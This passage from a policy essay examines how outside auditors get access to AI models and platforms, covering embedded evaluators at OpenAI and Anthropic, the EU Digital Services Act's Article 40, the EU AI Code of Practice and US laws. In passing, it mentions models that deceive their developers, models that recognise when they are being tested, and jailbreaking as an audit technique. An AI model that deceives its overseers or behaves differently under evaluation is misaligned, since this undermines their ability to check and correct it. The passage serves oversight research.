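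If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can complain to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go straight to the committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the organization being examined. Publicity is the remedy that doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI, because Transluce has editorial control of its report and can tell readers when restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

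In describing its terms, Transluce doesn't say what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. OpenAI must approve individual staff members and decides whether to grant access beyond the original list. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody at OpenAI ever mentions it.

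An evaluator who signs such an agreement takes on a new legal risk. X struggled to sue CCDH because it couldn't show a loss that the law would compensate. If an evaluator leaked a developer's secrets to a competitor, the developer would have much less trouble suing, because the evaluator had promised to keep them confidential and the damage from breaking that promise is easy to foresee. The agreement authorizes the testing, so it should rule out most hacking claims over work within its scope, but it also gives the company a stronger contract claim than it would have against an ordinary user.

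### A company that chooses its own examiner

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small for the task and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. It also points out that the two organizations are close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

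The comparison with banking is the weak point in Amodei's case. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change what it is doing, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR can only describe what it finds at Anthropic. It can't order changes or stop Anthropic from dismissing it.

Anthropic would answer that fully independent outsiders see almost nothing. No researcher with a paid account could have learned how fast the company's models were improving internally, or compared that with the company's own warning thresholds. In its case for embedding, Apollo Research adds that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Evaluators who can read training records and a model's written reasoning have some chance of noticing this, and a much better one than those who see only its answers.

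If an embedded evaluator such as METR published nothing for a year, the public couldn't tell whether it had found no problems, had lost its access or was still negotiating over redactions. A fixed schedule of reports would help, as would a duty to announce the end of an arrangement and the reason for it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

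The record so far favors the arrangements more than skeptics expected, because METR published a disagreement and disclosed heavy redactions within weeks. But neither finding required Anthropic to delay a product or admit to breaking a commitment. A harder test will come when an evaluator reports something that could cost the company billions of dollars. Ending the arrangement then would look terrible, which gives the evaluator some protection. But the NYU researchers had the same kind of protection when Facebook closed their accounts, and public criticism didn't get those accounts back.

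Access agreements give evaluators more access to the product than any other protection does, for as long as they last. They also reduce the risk of being sued over the testing itself, without requiring a court case. But the company being tested decides whether an agreement continues, so an evaluator can lose access with no right to get it back.

### Who is left out

The organizations inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study catastrophic or technical risks, such as models that deceive their developers or speed up their own development. None of OpenAI's four assignments concerns whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names or answers questions about polling places correctly. The groups that test for those problems still use ordinary accounts under the ordinary terms.

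Developers also have good reason to choose evaluators with a track record and secure computers. That rules out most freelancers and many academics, the people least able to pay for a lawyer. A journalist can hardly give a company the right to redact her story. Testing how a product treats a 15-year-old requires an account that the company believes belongs to a 15-year-old, which access to its offices would not provide. A broad safe harbor would help these researchers more than in-house access, provided it protected their accounts.

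Access agreements can also make safe harbors less likely. A developer that has let in METR or Apollo Research can tell lawmakers that it already accepts outside scrutiny, and may feel less pressure to protect other researchers. Transluce rejects that reasoning in its announcement, saying that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight and promising to support wider access for other researchers.

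## Laws that give researchers a right to access or test

METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies let them. A law can make access mandatory. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to qualifying researchers, even for projects the companies dislike. The United States has no comparable federal law.

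### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers one route to a service's public data and another to its non-public data. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them.

Under paragraph 12, a researcher applies directly to the company for data already visible on its site, such as posts and their like counts. She must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what her project needs. The project must also help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and human rights, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

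Paragraph 4 covers unpublished data, such as records of how a platform's algorithm ranks posts. The researcher must belong to a research organization and promise to publish her results free of charge. She applies to a national regulator instead of the company. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU headquarters, usually Ireland, makes the final decision and sends the company the request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

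Researchers could not make full use of paragraph 4 until detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025, according to the Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*. AlgorithmWatch, which gave up its Instagram project under pressure from Facebook in 2021, is already using paragraph 4 to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

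### The fine on X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It attributed €40 million of that to X's treatment of researchers. The reasons became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee posted a copy of the decision that they said they had obtained by subpoena.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how X handled applications for public data. For five months after paragraph 12 took effect in 2023, X had no procedure for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. Only three employees worked on the requests, all part-time, and X often questioned applicants about one point before rejecting them on another. The access it granted matched a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

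The Commission also rejected X's interpretation of the law. A researcher doesn't have to live in the EU or belong to an institution to get public data, and X can't make her pay for it. She may collect posts about elections outside the EU if they help to explain a risk in the EU. The Commission wrote that a contractual ban on collecting public data independently is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". In its view, researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public pages without asking first, because waiting for permission could cause undue delay. But if X detects and blocks a researcher, she has to show that she qualifies.

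That answers scraping bans much more directly than anything CCDH or hiQ obtained in the United States, but a court may overturn it. X's companies and Musk filed three cases against the decision on February 16, 2026, as heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports. One of the companies, X.AI Holdings, argues that the Commission interpreted paragraph 12 too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The argument has some force, because Article 40 mentions neither fees nor scraping. X's five months without a procedure seem harder to defend, since the law requires access "without undue delay".

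X agreed to change its practices while it fights the fine. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and change its terms to let them scrape public data. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The EU's Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had found the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in the audit, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

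Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has promised not to forbid scraping by contract, which is different from allowing it, since X could still block scrapers by technical means. They also note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits under the DSA.

Even researchers who get access may receive incomplete data. Bekavac's earlier comparison with test accounts found large gaps in what Meta and TikTok provide, and the 2026 analysis explains some of them. Meta's data tool left out Instagram accounts with too few followers, which excluded about 49% of the posts shown to the test accounts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable to researchers within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political content. X promises "appropriate volumes of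 data" in its plan but doesn't say what counts as appropriate.

### Suing for data in Berlin

Researchers can sue platforms under the DSA without waiting for the Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, sued X for data about Germany's February 2025 election. A court ordered X to provide the data, then lifted the order after a hearing in May, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. The court accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA but found that the group had waited too long to claim that the case was urgent. German courts typically expect a request for an urgent order within a month or two.

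DRI moved faster the next time. In November 2025 it asked X for data on Hungary's parliamentary election. X refused on December 12, and DRI sued five days later. A trial judge rejected the case for lack of jurisdiction. On February 17, 2026, almost eight weeks before the vote, the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) ordered X to provide posts, likes, replies and public profile information through June 30. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reported that the order took effect immediately.

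The court held that paragraph 12 gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without a regulator. It also rejected X's argument that DRI could not count as a researcher because it was an activist organization. The court reasoned that civil society groups with political goals can qualify because the DSA doesn't limit paragraph 12 to research institutions. Many of the groups that American companies and officials have targeted are openly political, so this part of the ruling could matter well beyond elections.

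DRI could also sue at home. EU rules normally require a plaintiff to sue where the company has its seat, which for X is Ireland. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for DRI and the legal group that supported it, say in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that suing in Ireland would cost more than most research projects could afford. The Berlin court relied on an exception for harmful acts. It reasoned that refusing the data could leave risks from X undetected, and that some of the resulting harm would occur in Berlin, where DRI planned to do the research.

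That reasoning stretches the exception, because most of the harm from undetected manipulation of a Hungarian election would presumably occur in Hungary. The trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion on jurisdiction, and other German courts don't have to follow the appeal ruling. Peers writes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court. Urgency was also easy to show because the election had a fixed date. A team studying how X affects teenagers over several years would find it harder.

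Even so, DRI won an order for access in time to use it, which US lawsuits have rarely delivered. The court also made X pay the costs of both rounds. But the ruling could not remove other pressures on DRI. On top of the US visa bans, the House Judiciary Committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, including some associated with DRI, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues.

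### What the DSA covers at OpenAI

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Claude was not designated with it. The Act can still cover an AI feature inside a designated service, which is why AlgorithmWatch can study Google's summaries.

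It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations don't use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Even if it doesn't, they expect the assessment to cover how the model selects and ranks sources.

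They say that paragraph 12 will entitle researchers to whatever data is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That could be very little, because ChatGPT writes most of its answers for one user in a private conversation, whereas anyone can read a post on X. If a researcher wanted to send ChatGPT 10,000 questions about polling places, she could argue that anyone can get such answers by asking. OpenAI could reply that the answers don't exist until she asks, so she wants to create data rather than read it. Neither paragraph mentions jailbreaking, and a right to data is a weak basis for claiming a right to bypass safeguards.

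Paragraph 4 looks more promising for AI auditors. An auditor could ask for figures on how often ChatGPT's search answers cite particular news sites, or for the results of OpenAI's own tests on election questions, and compare them with her own results. Unlike with its embedded evaluators, OpenAI would not choose who got the data. But the auditor would have to convince a regulator that her request relates to a systemic risk in the EU.

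### The EU's Code of Practice for AI models

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, comes closer to a right to test. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to make them fail, but doesn't require them to use outsiders. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

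Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test a model's systemic risks before release. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise that they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings.

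The word "technical" should mean that the promise covers closing an evaluator's account as well as suing her, which makes it resemble the two-part safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, which generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

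The promise protects evaluators who get access from a developer under the code, and the developer chooses them using criteria it must publish. An auditor who tests through an ordinary account can't assume that it covers her. The chapter also concentrates on severe risks, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model, so someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names would probably fall outside it.

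Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of it. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The fines are for breaches of the Act, not the code, and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that suspended an evaluator would weaken its claim to be following the code, but the evaluator would have no obvious way to get her access back, whereas DRI could take its claim under paragraph 12 to court.

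The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. An appointed expert would therefore not need the developer's permission. But only the Commission can use this power, so an auditor can't invoke it to get her own project approved.

### American laws and bills

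California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American law on frontier models. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer could meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that it used none. The law protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a danger. Members of the public, including outside testers, can report serious incidents to a state office, but the law doesn't stop a developer from closing a tester's account or suing her.

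New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also focuses on developers' safety plans and incident reports. It gives outsiders no right to test a model. Both laws may still help auditors indirectly, because auditors can check whether developers keep the specific promises in their published safety plans.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Congress didn't pass, would have given academics access rights much closer to those in Article 40. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed proposed studies, and platforms would have had to supply data for those it approved. The 2023 version would also have protected researchers from lawsuits for collecting platform data automatically, if they followed privacy rules.

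In 2022, the Knight Institute proposed a statutory safe harbor for journalists and researchers who use scraping, test accounts or data donation to study platforms in the public interest, provided they take care with people's privacy. A similar law for AI could protect researchers who use automated questions or jailbreaks. No such federal safe harbor exists.

Another approach is for the government to do the testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. The bill would not give the auditor who found the chemical-weapon flaw her own right to keep testing.

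### Objections to a right of access

Privacy is a serious objection to giving researchers large amounts of data, because universities can suffer data breaches too. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, X raised this objection against DRI without saying what was wrong with the group's security measures. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X can't plausibly consider the data too sensitive for researchers when it sells equivalent access to anyone who pays. That undermines X's position, but the data could still cause harm. A better reply is that Article 40 excludes researchers who can't keep the data secure, and that EU privacy law still applies to those who get it.

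The objection is stronger for ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and jobs, and removing the name from a long conversation may not hide who wrote it. Regulators could limit most researchers to totals and samples without personal details, or let them work with the data only on a secure system. These limits would make some studies impossible, but the studies of sources and election answers described above would not need private conversations.

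Companies also worry about trade secrets and security, since an AI developer's internal tests might help a competitor and details of a safeguard might help someone defeat it. To address this, paragraph 4 lets the company propose other data and leaves the decision to a regulator. The regulator may know less about AI than the developer does, but it has no product to protect. Anthropic, by contrast, decided for itself what to redact from METR's report.

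A right to jailbreak models would also attract people posing as auditors. A regulator could vet auditors and keep their identities from the developer during a test, but none of these laws sets up such a system.

In the United States, a company could argue that compulsory disclosure violates its freedom of speech. X made that argument against a California law requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects.

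A law that required X to hand over view counts would be easier to defend, because a view count is a fact rather than an opinion. But in 2019 another federal appeals court blocked a Maryland law that made news websites publish details of the political ads they ran, even though those details were factual. Congress would have a better chance with a law that made companies give data to approved researchers than with one that made them publish it. A law that only barred lawsuits against researchers would be safer still, because it wouldn't require companies to disclose anything.

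### Why access and immunity are different

A right to data doesn't necessarily protect a researcher from a lawsuit, and a law against lawsuits doesn't necessarily get her any data. The measures differ in which problem they address:

| Measure | Status | Access for outsiders | Protection from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, paragraph 12 | In force since 2023 | Public data from designated services | Contractual scraping bans are unlawful against eligible researchers, in the Commission's view |
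| DSA, paragraph 4 | Fully in effect since October 2025 | Unpublished data, through a regulator | No general immunity |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Free access to models for selected evaluators | A promise not to retaliate legally or technically |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | For certain employees only |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Not enacted | Platform data for approved studies | Immunity for some automated collection |

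Suppose a researcher in Ohio scrapes public posts on X to study an election in France. The Commission's decision suggests that she can qualify under paragraph 12, even though she lives outside the EU. But she accepted X's American terms, which ban scraping and require disputes to be heard in Texas. If X removes the ban only from its European terms, it could still sue her in Texas. The judge would have to decide how much weight to give a European regulator's view of a contract governed by Texas law.

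Even if X dropped the ban everywhere, it could still object to what she published. Article 40 gives her no defense to a claim that her findings were false and drove away advertisers. It also would not have helped Media Matters against the defamation suit by X's Irish subsidiary.

Immunity has the opposite weakness, because it would not have stopped Facebook from closing the NYU researchers' accounts. An AI auditor fully immune from lawsuits would still need a law requiring the developer to keep her account open or give her another way to test the model.
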